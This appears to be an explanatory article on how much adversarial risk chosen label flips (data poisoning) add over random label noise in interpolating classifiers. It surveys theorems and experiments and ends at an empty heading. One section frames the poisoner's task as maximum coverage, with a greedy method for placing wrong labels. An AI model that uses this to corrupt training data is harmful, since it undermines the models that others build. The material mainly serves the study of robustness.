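# Chosen versus random label flips: how much adversarial risk data poisoning adds over uniform label noise

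## The two ways of corrupting labels and the risk they are compared on

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. In supervised learning, an algorithm builds the classifier from a training set of inputs that people have already labeled by class. Some of those labels are usually wrong, because annotators make mistakes, images are ambiguous, or, in some settings, an attacker with access to the data changes labels on purpose. Researchers have studied both accidental and deliberate label errors for decades, mostly by measuring how often the trained classifier errs on new inputs.

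Suppose two training sets have the same size and the same number of wrong labels, but chance picked the mislabeled examples in one and an attacker picked them in the other. A narrower question is how much easier the attacker's choice makes it to cause the resulting classifier to err by slightly altering a test input. Paleka and Sanyal (2023) make this comparison directly in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

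### The random corrupter and the poisoner

A label flip replaces a training example's correct label with a wrong one and leaves the input unchanged. With two classes, each example has only one possible wrong label, so two corrupted copies of a training set can differ only in which examples are mislabeled.

The random corrupter flips each training label independently with the same probability η, the noise rate, and leaves the inputs as drawn from the data distribution. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced this model, which is also called uniform label noise or random classification noise. The paper's example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers, who sometimes misses a stash or stops an ordinary traveller in whose luggage someone else has hidden contraband. The model requires η to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

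The poisoner is an attacker who chooses which points carry wrong labels, up to a fixed number N, the budget. In an early study of such attackers, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert the training of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) distinguishes noise from poisoning by how the examples are selected and whether there is a budget. A random mechanism determines where noise can occur, without a budget, whereas a poisoner selects the examples and has a budget from the start. In some intermediate models, chance picks the examples and an adversary decides what to do with them.

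For a fair comparison, the poisoner should be allowed to flip as many labels as the random corrupter flips on average, which is N = ηm for a training set of m examples. With m = 2,000 and η = 5%, N is 100.

### Test error and adversarial risk

Write μ for the distribution from which inputs come, c(x) for the true label of an input x, and f for the trained classifier. The test error of f is the probability that it mislabels a random new input:

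test error(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ c(x) ], with x drawn from μ.

The adversarial risk of f at radius ρ is the probability that a random test input has some point within distance ρ to which f gives a label other than the input's true one:

R(f, ρ) = P[ there is a z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ρ and f(z) ≠ c(x) ], with x drawn from μ.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) gives both definitions. They coincide at ρ = 0, and adversarial risk cannot fall as ρ grows. The double bars denote a distance the analyst chooses. For images, it is often the largest change to any single pixel.

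The adversary in "adversarial risk" is someone who tampers with inputs after training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this an evasion attack. This person need not be connected to the poisoner, so adversarial risk is just as meaningful when every wrong label in the training set came from an honest mistake.

How much the two measures can differ depends on how the classifier handles wrong labels. An interpolating classifier reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. This is possible only if no input appears in the training set with both labels, but when inputs vary continuously, exact repeats have probability zero. Neural networks often come close to interpolating. Sanyal and colleagues note that networks trained in the standard way reach essentially zero error on the training set even when it contains label noise, and still do well on new inputs.

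In the equal-groups example, a small artificial case, the inputs fall into 100 groups, all of one class, each with probability 0.01. Any two inputs in the same group lie within ρ of each other, and different groups lie more than 2ρ apart. Inputs vary continuously inside each group. The classifier gives the right label everywhere except at the wrongly labelled training inputs, where it repeats the wrong label. Its test error is zero because a new input has zero probability of exactly matching a training input. But one wrong label in a group puts every input in that group within ρ of an error, so the whole group counts towards adversarial risk. If the wrong labels fall in 60 of the groups, the adversarial risk is 0.6, but the test error is still zero, so checking only accuracy on held-out data would not reveal the problem.

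Sanyal and colleagues constructed a family of distributions and a class of classifiers, some of which fit every noisy training label and still have zero test error. Given enough training examples, however, every classifier in the class that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least 0.1. Two years earlier, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) had argued in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that any interpolating method must have abundant adversarial examples if there is any label noise.

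Adversarial risk has a second source besides wrong labels. The formula compares f(z) with c(x), the true label of the original input, and not with the true label of z. An input close to the border between two classes therefore counts even if the classifier is perfect. To set this contribution aside, Paleka and Sanyal work with a substitute, the proxy risk. If S is the set of wrongly labelled training inputs, the proxy risk is the probability that a random test input lies within ρ of one of them:

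P(S, ρ) = P[ there is an s in S with ‖s − x‖ ≤ ρ ], with x drawn from μ.

The proxy risk is the share of the distribution covered by the union of balls of radius ρ around the mislabeled points, so it does not depend on the classifier. If inputs of different classes always lie more than ρ apart, the proxy risk is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every interpolating classifier. Such a classifier errs at each mislabeled point s, and an adversary can move any input x within ρ of s to s. The adversarial risk may be higher, because a classifier may also err in a region around s or in places unrelated to the wrong labels.

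### Flipping labels in place and inserting new points

The word "poisoner" covers two kinds of attacker. One flips up to N labels in an existing training set. The other adds new, wrongly labelled points, which can be anywhere in the support of the distribution, that is, wherever inputs can occur.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, describe in-place flipping as "nasty classification noise". Insertion is a restricted form of what they call additive noise, in which an adversary inspects a clean sample of n points and adds nη/(1 − η) arbitrary ones. The added points then make up a share η of the enlarged set, so 1,900 clean examples at η = 5% allow 100 additions, for a total of 2,000.

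Writers on security do not always distinguish flipping the labels of existing examples from inserting new, mislabelled ones. In the NIST taxonomy, label flipping means that an adversary generates training examples with "incorrect or altered labels", which fits either attack. The survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, reserves "label modification" for attacks that leave the inputs unchanged and puts fabricated examples in a separate category. Paleka and Sanyal introduce their comparison with an adversary who flips the labels of a subset of the training set, but their result concerns the stronger attacker, who inserts examples. The poisoner they define inserts N = ηm arbitrary points of the support with wrong labels, and the other m − N examples are then drawn at random with correct labels.

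The inserting poisoner is stronger for two reasons. First, an in-place poisoner can flip only the labels of points already in the sample. A group of inputs with probability 0.0005 has no member in about 37% of training sets of 2,000, and in those sets he has nothing in the group to flip. Second, the inserting poisoner can place his points exactly. Suppose inputs are uniform on a line segment of length 1 and ρ = 0.1. If he inserts wrongly labeled points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the five balls of radius ρ around them cover the whole segment. An in-place poisoner with five flips must use the sampled points nearest those positions, which will be very close to them in a large sample.

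Flipping a label in place removes a correct example as well as creating a wrong one. In a region where the learner takes a majority vote, a flip therefore shifts the balance by two, compared with one for an insertion. This makes no difference to proxy risk, because its formula contains only the wrong points.

### A fixed rate and a fixed number

The noise rate, which is a probability, is easy to confuse with the budget, which is a count. At η = 5% and m = 2,000, the random corrupter flips 100 labels on average, with a standard deviation of just under 10, so about 95% of training sets contain between 81 and 119 wrong labels. The poisoner can flip 100 labels every time. This variation hardly matters in large training sets. At m = 200,000, the standard deviation is about 1% of the mean.

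The number of corrupted examples can be fixed or random, whether an adversary or chance selects them. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversary who sees the entire data set and chooses which examples to corrupt, but must corrupt a random number of them, drawn from the same binomial distribution as the random corrupter's.

The distinction matters more when the size of the training set changes. A hundred wrong labels are 5% of 2,000 examples and 0.05% of 200,000, but their proxy risk is the same in both cases if they sit at the same inputs, so adding clean data does not reduce it. At a fixed rate of 5%, the larger training set has 10,000 random flips, which cover much more of the input space than 100 do. The same noise rate means the same number of flips only when the training sets are equal in size, so anyone who compares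 a small poisoned set with a large noisy one has to state which of the two is held fixed.

### Why the poisoner is never worse

Suppose both sides get N wrong labels and the same radius ρ. The inserting poisoner's best proxy risk is the largest value of P(S, ρ) over all sets S of N points in the support. The random corrupter's wrong labels fall on N random draws from μ, which are also points in the support. The poisoner could have inserted those same points, so the poisoner's best proxy risk is at least as high as the random corrupter's on every draw.

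The in-place poisoner falls between them. Faced with a given sample, he can flip the very examples that chance would have flipped, or better ones, and the inserting poisoner can copy whatever he does:

random flips ≤ best flips in place ≤ best insertion (same N, same ρ).

*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, a 2026 paper on selecting training data, describes the in-place attacker in the same way and treats uniform flips as the special case in which the adversary has no strategy.

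If the random corrupter flips labels at a fixed rate, it may by chance produce 115 wrong labels and a higher proxy risk than the poisoner can reach with 100, but this variation does not raise its average risk. Let p be the probability of the ball of radius ρ around a test input. The chance that none of k randomly chosen, wrongly labelled points falls in the ball is (1 − p)^k. Because this function is convex in k, its average when k varies around a mean of N is at least its value at k = N. The random corrupter's mean proxy risk is therefore no higher than with exactly N flips, and so still no higher than the poisoner's.

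The inequality applies to the poisoner's best choice of points. A poisoner who chooses badly can produce less risk than random flips. In the equal-groups example, putting all 100 wrong labels in a single group would give a proxy risk of 0.01, and almost any random draw would give a higher one. Even the best choice may add no risk over random flips. If all inputs lay within ρ of each other, one wrong label, chosen or random, would put every input at risk.

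The size of the gap remains open, but Paleka and Sanyal proved that choosing the points gives the poisoner only a limited advantage. With high probability, random flips at the same noise rate reach at least half of the inserting poisoner's best proxy risk, provided that the random corrupter gets twice the radius and, where the poisoner's risk is not itself small, more random flips through a training set larger by about a logarithmic factor.

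## How a wrong label creates adversarial risk

An interpolating classifier errs at any wrongly labelled training input s. An adversary can therefore cause an error on any input within ρ of s that has the same true class by moving it onto s, however the classifier labels other points. With two classes, s poses no risk to inputs of the other class, because its wrong label is the right label for them.

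The ball around one wrong label usually holds a negligible share of the inputs. Wrong labels do serious harm when their balls together cover much of the distribution. A poisoner can choose which labels to flip to get that coverage, whereas random flips produce it only by chance. The harm from random flips therefore depends on how many there are.

### The first guarantee

Sanyal and colleagues proved the first theorem about this. Suppose that J balls of radius ρ/2 have a total probability of at least c₁, that each has probability at least c₂/J, and that all the inputs in any one ball belong to the same class. If the random corrupter flips labels at rate η and

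m ≥ (J / (ηc₂)) · log(J/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least c₁ at radius ρ. The logarithm is natural, and δ is the permitted chance of an unlucky training set.

A training example lands in a given ball and gets a flipped label with probability at least ηc₂/J. The chance that none of the m examples does so is at most (1 − ηc₂/J)^m ≤ exp(−mηc₂/J), which is at most δ/J for the stated m. By a union bound over the J balls, every ball contains a wrong label with probability at least 1 − δ. When this happens, every input in every ball is at risk, because two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart.

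In the equal-groups example, J is 100 and both constants are 1, provided each group fits in a ball of radius ρ/2. With η = 5% and δ = 5%, the theorem requires about 15,200 training examples to show that every input is at risk.

Paleka and Sanyal call two of the conditions extremely strong. Every ball must have at least a minimum probability, and no ball may contain more than one class. Real data may not contain such balls. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found that images of different classes were not much farther apart than images of the same class. A ball wide enough to hold many cat images would therefore probably hold some dog images too.

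### The covering theorem

Their own theorem drops both conditions. Choose any closed and bounded set C of inputs with positive probability μ(C), and let K be its covering number at radius ρ/2, the smallest number of balls of that radius that together contain C. If

m ≥ (8K / (μ(C)η)) · log(2K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier that interpolates the training set has

R(f, ρ) ≥ μ(C)/4.

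The proof first splits C by true label and keeps the more probable part, C₀, which has probability at least μ(C)/2. The rest of the proof uses only the inputs and wrongly labelled training points that lie in C₀. These all have the same true class, so it doesn't matter whether a ball also contains inputs of the other class.

The K balls cover C₀, but some may hold so little probability that no flip is likely to land in them. The sparse-ball lemma lets the proof discard these balls. A ball is sparse if it holds less than 1/(2K) of the probability of C₀. There are at most K sparse balls, so together they hold less than K × 1/(2K), or half, of that probability. The remaining balls therefore cover at least half of C₀ by probability, and each holds at least 1/(2K) of the total. More generally, for any α between 0 and 1, discarding every ball that holds less than α/K of the total probability loses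 at most α of it.

It remains to show that each remaining ball receives a wrong label. A training example lands in C₀ and in a given remaining ball with probability at least

(μ(C)/2) × 1/(2K) = μ(C)/(4K),

and the random corrupter flips its label with probability η, independently of where it landed. The chance that the ball gets no wrongly labelled point of C₀ is therefore at most

(1 − ημ(C)/(4K))^m ≤ exp(−mημ(C)/(4K)).

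For the m in the theorem, the right-hand side is at most (δ/2K)². There are at most K balls, so summing this bound over them shows that the chance of missing at least one is well below δ.

Now suppose every remaining ball contains such a point. Any input of C₀ in the same ball is within ρ of that point and has the same true class, so the input is at risk. These inputs make up at least half of C₀, and C₀ makes up at least half of C, so they have measure at least μ(C)/4.

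Paleka and Sanyal first count the examples in C₀ and then the flips in each ball, which is where their constant 8 comes from. Counting both at once, as here, requires only (4K/(μ(C)η)) · log(K/δ) examples. Their printed appendix also contains a few small errors. In the proof of the lemma, the threshold is written as α instead of α/K, and one inequality in the bound on missed balls points the wrong way. The theorem is correct once these are fixed.

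In the equal-groups example, take C to be all the inputs. No ball of radius ρ/2 can touch two groups, so K = 100. With η = 5% and δ = 5%, the requirement is

(800/0.05) × log(4,000) ≈ 132,700 examples,

for a guaranteed risk of one quarter. The earlier theorem guaranteed a risk of 1 from 15,200, so when its conditions do hold, it is the better one to use. Both are cautious. In this example, a direct calculation shows that about 800 training examples are enough for random flips to reach at least 25 of the 100 groups in more than 95% of training sets.

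The freedom to choose C matters more when the groups are unequal. The heavy-and-light example has the same geometry, but 10 groups have probability 0.05 each and 1,000 groups have probability 0.0005 each. If C consists of the heavy groups alone, then K = 10 and μ(C) = 0.5, and about 19,200 examples guarantee a risk of one eighth. If C includes every group, then K = 1,010, and about 1.7 million examples guarantee a risk of one quarter. Doubling the guaranteed risk therefore requires roughly 90 times as much data. Finding the best C for a given level of risk is an optimisation problem, and Paleka and Sanyal do not know whether it is tractable in general.

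### Why high dimension weakens the guarantee

The theorem is hard to apply because the covering number usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the required sample grows with it. A sharper proof could not remove this growth in general, because Paleka and Sanyal also constructed a case in which an exponentially large noisy sample does almost no harm.

In their construction, inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the true label is 1 where the first coordinate exceeds ½ and 0 elsewhere. The adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ, for any ρ below ¼. The training set has 1.01^d examples, rounded down, and the noise rate can take any value. The classifier follows the true rule everywhere except at the training points, where it repeats the given label. It therefore interpolates the training data, but its adversarial risk still tends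 to zero as d grows.

An input can be at risk in only two ways: it lies within ρ of a training point, or it lies within ρ of the border between the classes. By symmetry, the chance of lying within ρ of a particular training point equals the chance that the first coordinate is at least 1 − ρ²/2. Being near the border requires a first coordinate of at least ½ − ρ. Since ρ is below ¼, both events require a coordinate above ¼. On a high-dimensional sphere that is very rare, because the squares of all d coordinates must sum to 1 and no single one is likely to be large. A standard bound for spherical caps puts the probability at no more than exp(−d/32). (The exponent in the printed proof, d/40, does not quite follow from the method used there, which gives about d/60, but that is still enough.) The adversarial risk is therefore at most

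(1.01^d + 1) · exp(−d/32),

which shrinks to zero because 1.01^d is only about exp(d/100). For d = 784, the sample has about 2,400 examples and the risk is below one in ten million. For d = 3,072, the sample would have about 19 trillion examples and the risk would be smaller still.

These are the dimensions of two standard image sets. MNIST images are handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. Paleka and Sanyal estimated what the covering theorem would require for MNIST if C were the whole cube of possible images, with each pixel between 0 and 1 and distance measured by the largest change to any pixel. For ρ = 0.2, they give a sample size of at least 10^784, which is too high. A ball of radius 0.1 in this distance is a cube of side 0.2, and five of them span each axis, so K is 5^784, or about 10^548. At 10% noise and 95% confidence, the theorem's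 other factors raise the requirement to about 10^553 examples. The correction makes no practical difference, since MNIST has only tens of thousands of training images.

Real images fill only a tiny part of the cube, so a better choice of C might have a far smaller covering number. Paleka and Sanyal tested this idea on CIFAR-10. If the data effectively had k dimensions, K would grow like (1/ρ)^k, and a fixed level of risk at a fixed sample size would require η · ρ^k to stay constant. In the experimental curves for one network, adversarial error reached 80% both at 70% noise with ρ = 0.001 and at 10% noise with ρ = 0.004. A fourfold increase in radius therefore made up for a sevenfold drop in noise, which gives 4^k ≈ 7 and k ≈ 1.4. That is implausibly low for photographs of animals and vehicles, so something other than the coverage of small balls must also be raising the adversarial error.

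### Harm at ordinary sample sizes

Sanyal and colleagues produced the experimental curves by training networks on data with random label noise and then attacking them. Their attack, projected gradient descent, changes an input in many small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed radius. The attack can miss errors, so the error rates it finds are lower bounds on adversarial risk.

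The first experiment used an artificial problem built from two MNIST images, a zero and a one. Each of the 4,000 training examples was one of these images with random noise added to the pixels, and a share η of the labels was then flipped. When the pixel noise was weak (variance 0.1), the examples of each class were so alike that the network could not learn the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With strong noise (variance 0.5), the network learned every label, and adversarial error rose more than test error. With intermediate noise (variance 0.3), adversarial error climbed quickly as soon as the network began to memorise wrong labels, while test error remained very low.

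In the same experiment, Sanyal and colleagues projected the network's internal representation of the data onto two dimensions at several points in training. After 20 iterations, the network classified the correctly labelled examples well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and the attack found few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, the network had fitted the wrong labels too, and the attack found many more. Most of them lay close to wrongly labelled training points of the same true class, as the ball argument predicts.

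They gave random labels to a share of the images in the full MNIST training set, which has tens of thousands of examples, and trained a convolutional network on it. As that share grew, adversarial error rose sharply, while test error rose much more slowly. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, which is similar in size, with three common architectures (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19).

Label noise does not explain all of the vulnerability, because Sanyal and colleagues also report that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. The experiments do show that, in these networks, random label noise adds adversarial error at sample sizes where the covering theorem gives no guarantee.

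### The learner's contribution

The harmless classifier on the sphere is wrong at isolated points and right immediately beside them, and no ordinary training procedure would produce it. Paleka and Sanyal propose that the missing factor is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some classifiers over others that fit the training set equally well. If the method favours classifiers that spread each error over a wide region, a few wrong labels can create a large adversarial risk.

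They illustrate this with inputs in the plane that all lie on a horizontal line of length W. The true label is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right half, and a gap between the halves ensures that the border causes no risk. But an adversary may also move inputs off the line. The training set has on the order of 1/η examples, so the expected number of wrong labels stays constant.

One classifier that fits such data is wrong only at the mislabelled points, each of which puts a stretch of length 2ρ at risk. A second classifier joins each mislabelled point on the left half to a T-shaped region of label 1. The stem of the T meets the line only at that point, but the head lies ρ above the line and extends γ to either side. An adversary can move any input under the head straight up by ρ to get the wrong label, so each mislabelled point puts a stretch of length 2γ at risk. With W = 1, ρ = 0.001,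 γ = 0.2 and one mislabelled point in the middle of the left half, the first classifier has an adversarial risk of about 0.002 and the second about 0.4, although they agree at every training point.

The formal theorem states that the risk is constant for the T-shaped class and proportional to ρ for the other. The risk for the T-shaped class is proportional to γ/W, so it is constant only if γ is comparable to W. The class as printed also has a flaw: its classifiers assign label 1 on the line only at finitely many points, so they are wrong on almost all of the right half even without noise. Letting them follow the true rule there repairs the example. Even then, the example shows only that a learner's bias could have this effect, and whether neural networks have such a bias is an empirical question.

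Paleka and Sanyal looked for T-shaped regions in a small network. They drew 50 points in three dimensions. The first coordinate was uniform between 0 and 1, and the label depended on which side of 0.5 it fell. The other two were normally distributed around zero, the third with very little spread. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons until it fitted all 50 points. They then plotted the network's decisions on three slices, with the third coordinate fixed at −0.04, 0 and 0.04.

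The network trained on noisy labels gave almost every point on the upper outer slice one label and almost every point on the lower outer slice the other. A move of 0.04 along the third coordinate was therefore enough to change the label of nearly any input on the middle slice, and Paleka and Sanyal put the adversarial risk at 100%. Balls of radius 0.04 around the wrongly labeled points covered far less of the middle slice. The pattern appeared in all three runs. It is suggestive, but it comes from a visual reading of plots for 50 points and depends on how far the outer slices are from the data. If the stated spread of 0.001 is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and a shift of 0.04 hardly leaves the region where inputs occur.

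Some theoretical work independently supports the idea that training favours fragile solutions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) identifies settings in which gradient training of a two-layer ReLU network, whose neurons output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, provably ends at a classifier that small input changes can fool, even though a robust network that classifies the training set correctly exists. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) shows that architecture also matters. For clustered data on which earlier work had shown ReLU networks to be fragile, it proves that switching to a polynomial version of ReLU makes the trained network robust. Neither result depends on label noise, so they show that inductive bias can cause fragility, but not that it multiplies the effect of wrong labels.

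### An open conjecture

Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that if a simple network with one hidden layer of k neurons interpolates noisy labels in d dimensions, its adversarial risk exceeds a constant once the training set has about poly(k, d)/η examples, where poly(k, d) is some polynomial in k and d. The covering theorem requires a number of examples exponential in d, so the conjecture, if true, would bring the guarantee much closer to realistic sample sizes.

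It was modeled on a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020) about a network's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. They conjectured that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits n generic noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k), so a small network can fit the noise only by being steep somewhere. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved this up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise-linear neurons, with no restriction on the size of the weights.

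That leaves Paleka and Sanyal's conjecture open, because a classifier can be steep in places without putting many inputs at risk. Their own classifier on the sphere jumps at every wrongly labelled point, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite, yet its adversarial risk tends to zero. A proof would have to show that the steep places lie close to a constant share of the inputs. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture.

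The conjecture is also informative only if its unspecified polynomial allows sample sizes at which interpolating networks still exist. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves a quantitative version of an earlier observation that, at a fixed noise level, fitting noisy labels at all requires a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of examples. A network with k hidden neurons has about kd parameters. If the polynomial grows much faster than kd, no such network can interpolate a training set of the required size at a fixed noise rate, and the conjecture is vacuously true.

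For arbitrary learners, the exponential dependence on dimension also appears in the Lipschitz constant. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that any function interpolating n noisy examples in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of order at least n^(1/d). This rules out a bounded Lipschitz constant only when n grows faster than exponentially in d.

### Regression: one learner, then all of them

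The clearest proof that a particular learner turns noise into vulnerability comes from regression, where the labels are numbers and the risk is a squared error. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression with more weights than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and the standard choice is the shortest one. Under known conditions this overfitting is benign, meaning that the error on new inputs tends to zero as the sample grows, even though the fit reproduces all the noise. Hao and Zhang proved that, under the same conditions and with noise that is not too small, the adversarial risk grows without bound for any fixed radius, even though the true function is robust.

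In a linear model, an adversary who can move an input by a distance a can change the prediction by up to a times the length of the weight vector. In benign overfitting, the model fits the noise with many weak features, each of which varies so little that it hardly affects the prediction for a typical input. Fitting noise with them requires large weights. If the noise has variance σ² and the weak features have total variance T, the noise adds roughly nσ²/T to the squared length of the weight vector. Hao and Zhang's condition on the noise amounts to requiring that this quantity grow without limit. Typical inputs vary little along the weak features, but an adversary can move an input in any direction, including that of the weight vector.

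Without noise, the shortest fit is a projection of the true weight vector, so it cannot be longer than that vector and remains robust. This confirms that the noise causes the adversarial risk. Ridge regression penalises long weight vectors, but Hao and Zhang showed that, under somewhat stronger conditions, no penalty strength makes both the ordinary and the adversarial risk small. They also extended the divergence result to two-layer neural networks in a regime where training barely moves the weights and the network behaves almost like a linear model.

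These results apply to particular ways of fitting the training data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) contrasts them with a 2024 result by Wang and colleagues that two-layer networks trained on attacked inputs can reach nearly optimal error under attack.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied instead how well the best possible interpolating method can do. They assumed a smooth true function on a d-dimensional cube, inputs spread fairly evenly over the cube, and normally distributed label noise. They derived a minimax rate, which is the smallest worst-case risk that any interpolating method can achieve, up to constant factors.

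The best strategy resembles the classifier on the sphere. It starts with a good estimate that doesn't fit the noise, then changes it only at the training points, or in tiny neighbourhoods of them, to match the labels. Without an adversary, these changes add no risk, but an adversary with radius r can move a test input to whichever training point within reach has the largest noise. The unavoidable extra risk is the average, over test inputs, of the largest squared noise within distance r.

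The extra risk depends on n·r^d, which is roughly the number of training points within reach. While n·r^d is small, the extra risk is proportional to it. Once n·r^d reaches order 1, the risk no longer tends to zero, and when n·r^d is larger than a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(n·r^d). At that stage, an estimate that is always zero has lower risk in the limit.

Peng and Yang call one consequence the "curse of sample size". More data puts more noisy points within a fixed radius, so an interpolating method becomes less robust as the sample grows. In two dimensions with r = 0.01, n·r^d is 0.1 for 1,000 examples, 1 for 10,000 and 100 for a million. The minimax risk of methods that do not interpolate never increases with n. Interpolating classifiers also become less robust with more data under a fixed noise rate, although their adversarial risk cannot exceed 1.

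Their one-dimensional simulations show the gap between methods. The true function was x³ − x on [−2, 2], with 80 training examples, and the table gives the median loss over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Loss with no attack | Loss at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial fit, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same fit, forced to within about 0.9 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same fit, forced to within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
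| Singular-kernel fit, exact interpolation | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact interpolation | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights, exact interpolation | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows show the effect of interpolation alone, because they start from the same fit and differ only in how closely it must follow the labels. Their results are indistinguishable without an attack but differ by a factor of three under a small one. The network's results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard error of 2.155 at r = 0.05, so its exact place in the ranking is uncertain.

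Peng and Yang conclude from the minimax rate that no change of architecture can give an interpolating network optimal robustness. The strength of this conclusion depends on the dimension, because the risk stops converging at a radius of order n^(−1/d). For 10,000 examples, that radius is 0.01 in two dimensions but about 0.3 in eight, which is why they also write of a "blessing of dimensionality". For 50,000 examples in 784 dimensions, it is about 0.99, almost the full range of a pixel. Like the covering theorem, the result applies to every interpolating method but cannot explain the damage that label noise does to MNIST networks at a radius of 0.2.

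## What the poisoner gains by choosing the points

A poisoner with N wrong labels guarantees the most harm by placing them so that the balls of radius ρ around them cover as much of the distribution's probability mass as possible. How much he gains over random flips depends on how the inputs are distributed in space.

### Why proxy risk needs well-separated classes

The proxy risk P(S, ρ) counts every input within ρ of a wrongly labelled point, including inputs whose true label matches that wrong label. It is therefore a reliable lower bound on the adversarial risk of an interpolating classifier only if different classes lie more than ρ apart.

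If classes lie more than 2ρ apart, the bound is exact. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier that gives each point the label of the class with the nearest inputs is then correct at every point within ρ of any input. Changing that classifier's answer only at the wrongly labelled training points makes it interpolate the training data, with an adversarial risk equal to the proxy risk. A poisoner who maximises proxy risk therefore maximises the lowest adversarial risk an interpolating classifier could have, which is the poisoner's aim in Paleka and Sanyal's setup.

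Standard image sets appear to meet the condition. Yang and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image of another class, measured as the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.737 in MNIST, where attacks typically use a radius of 0.1, and 0.212 in CIFAR-10, where they use 0.031. The margin was smallest in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the smallest distance was 0.094, about three times the usual radius, after the researchers removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. *OCCAM* (2024) reports a similar check for identical images with different labels, which would make interpolation impossible. There were 4 among 40,000 images from Tiny ImageNet and none in CIFAR-10.

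These measurements come from finite samples, so the underlying distributions could still contain closer pairs. Where classes do come within ρ of each other, the poisoner's problem keeps the same form if he counts only the inputs in each ball that share its centre's true class.

### A covering problem

The inserting poisoner wants the N centres, anywhere in the support of μ, that achieve

V = max μ( B(s₁) ∪ B(s₂) ∪ … ∪ B(s_N) ),

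where B(s) is the ball of radius ρ around s. This is an instance of maximum coverage: given a list of sets, pick N whose union has the greatest weight. Church and ReVelle, in *The Maximal Covering Location Problem*, posed the same question about public facilities such as fire stations. A planner can afford a fixed number of stations and wants as many people as possible to live within a given distance of one. For the poisoner, wrong labels take the place of stations, inputs take the place of residents, and ρ is the service distance.

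The greedy method first picks the ball with the highest probability, then repeatedly picks the ball that adds the most probability not yet covered, until the budget runs out. Taking the N most probable balls does not solve the problem, because two of them may hold mostly the same inputs.

Greedy choice can still miss the best answer, because it never changes an earlier pick. Suppose the only inputs are at positions 0 to 5 on a line, spaced ρ apart, with probabilities 0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. A wrong label covers its own position and the ones next to it, so labels at positions 1 and 4 would cover everything. The greedy method starts at position 2, which covers 0.55, and its second label can add only 0.3. Church and ReVelle also tried a version that can move earlier picks. If the second label is at position 4, that version moves the first to position 1 and reaches full coverage.

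The loss has a limit when the poisoner works from a finite list of candidate centres. Let V now be the best coverage available from that list, and let G be what the greedy picks cover so far. The best N balls together would add at least V − G, so at least one of them would add (V − G)/N or more, and the next greedy pick does no worse. Each pick therefore multiplies the shortfall V − G by at most 1 − 1/N. After N picks,

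G ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/N)^N) · V ≥ (1 − 1/e) · V ≈ 0.63 V.

Filmus, Schwartz and Smal (2024), in *Separating Coverage and Submodular*, trace this guarantee to 1978. Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*, proved it for a general problem in which the elements to cover have weights, just as the inputs here have probabilities. Feige, in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, showed that if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee a better ratio on every list of sets.

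Choosing points from a finite list of candidates loses little coverage if the list is dense enough. If every possible input lies within τ of some candidate, then N candidates with radius ρ + τ can cover everything that the best unrestricted choice of N points covers with radius ρ.

A poisoner who can flip a fixed share c of the candidates has a slightly better guarantee. Filmus and colleagues give an efficient method that reaches at least 1 − (1 − c)^(1/c) times the optimum, or about 0.64 times the optimum when c is 5%.

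The difficulty of finding the exact optimum gives a defender little protection. The guarantee covers the worst case, and many cases are easier. Church and ReVelle's linear programs produced optimal answers almost 80% of the time. When the sets do not overlap, the greedy method is optimal because it takes the largest sets first.

### What the poisoner has to know

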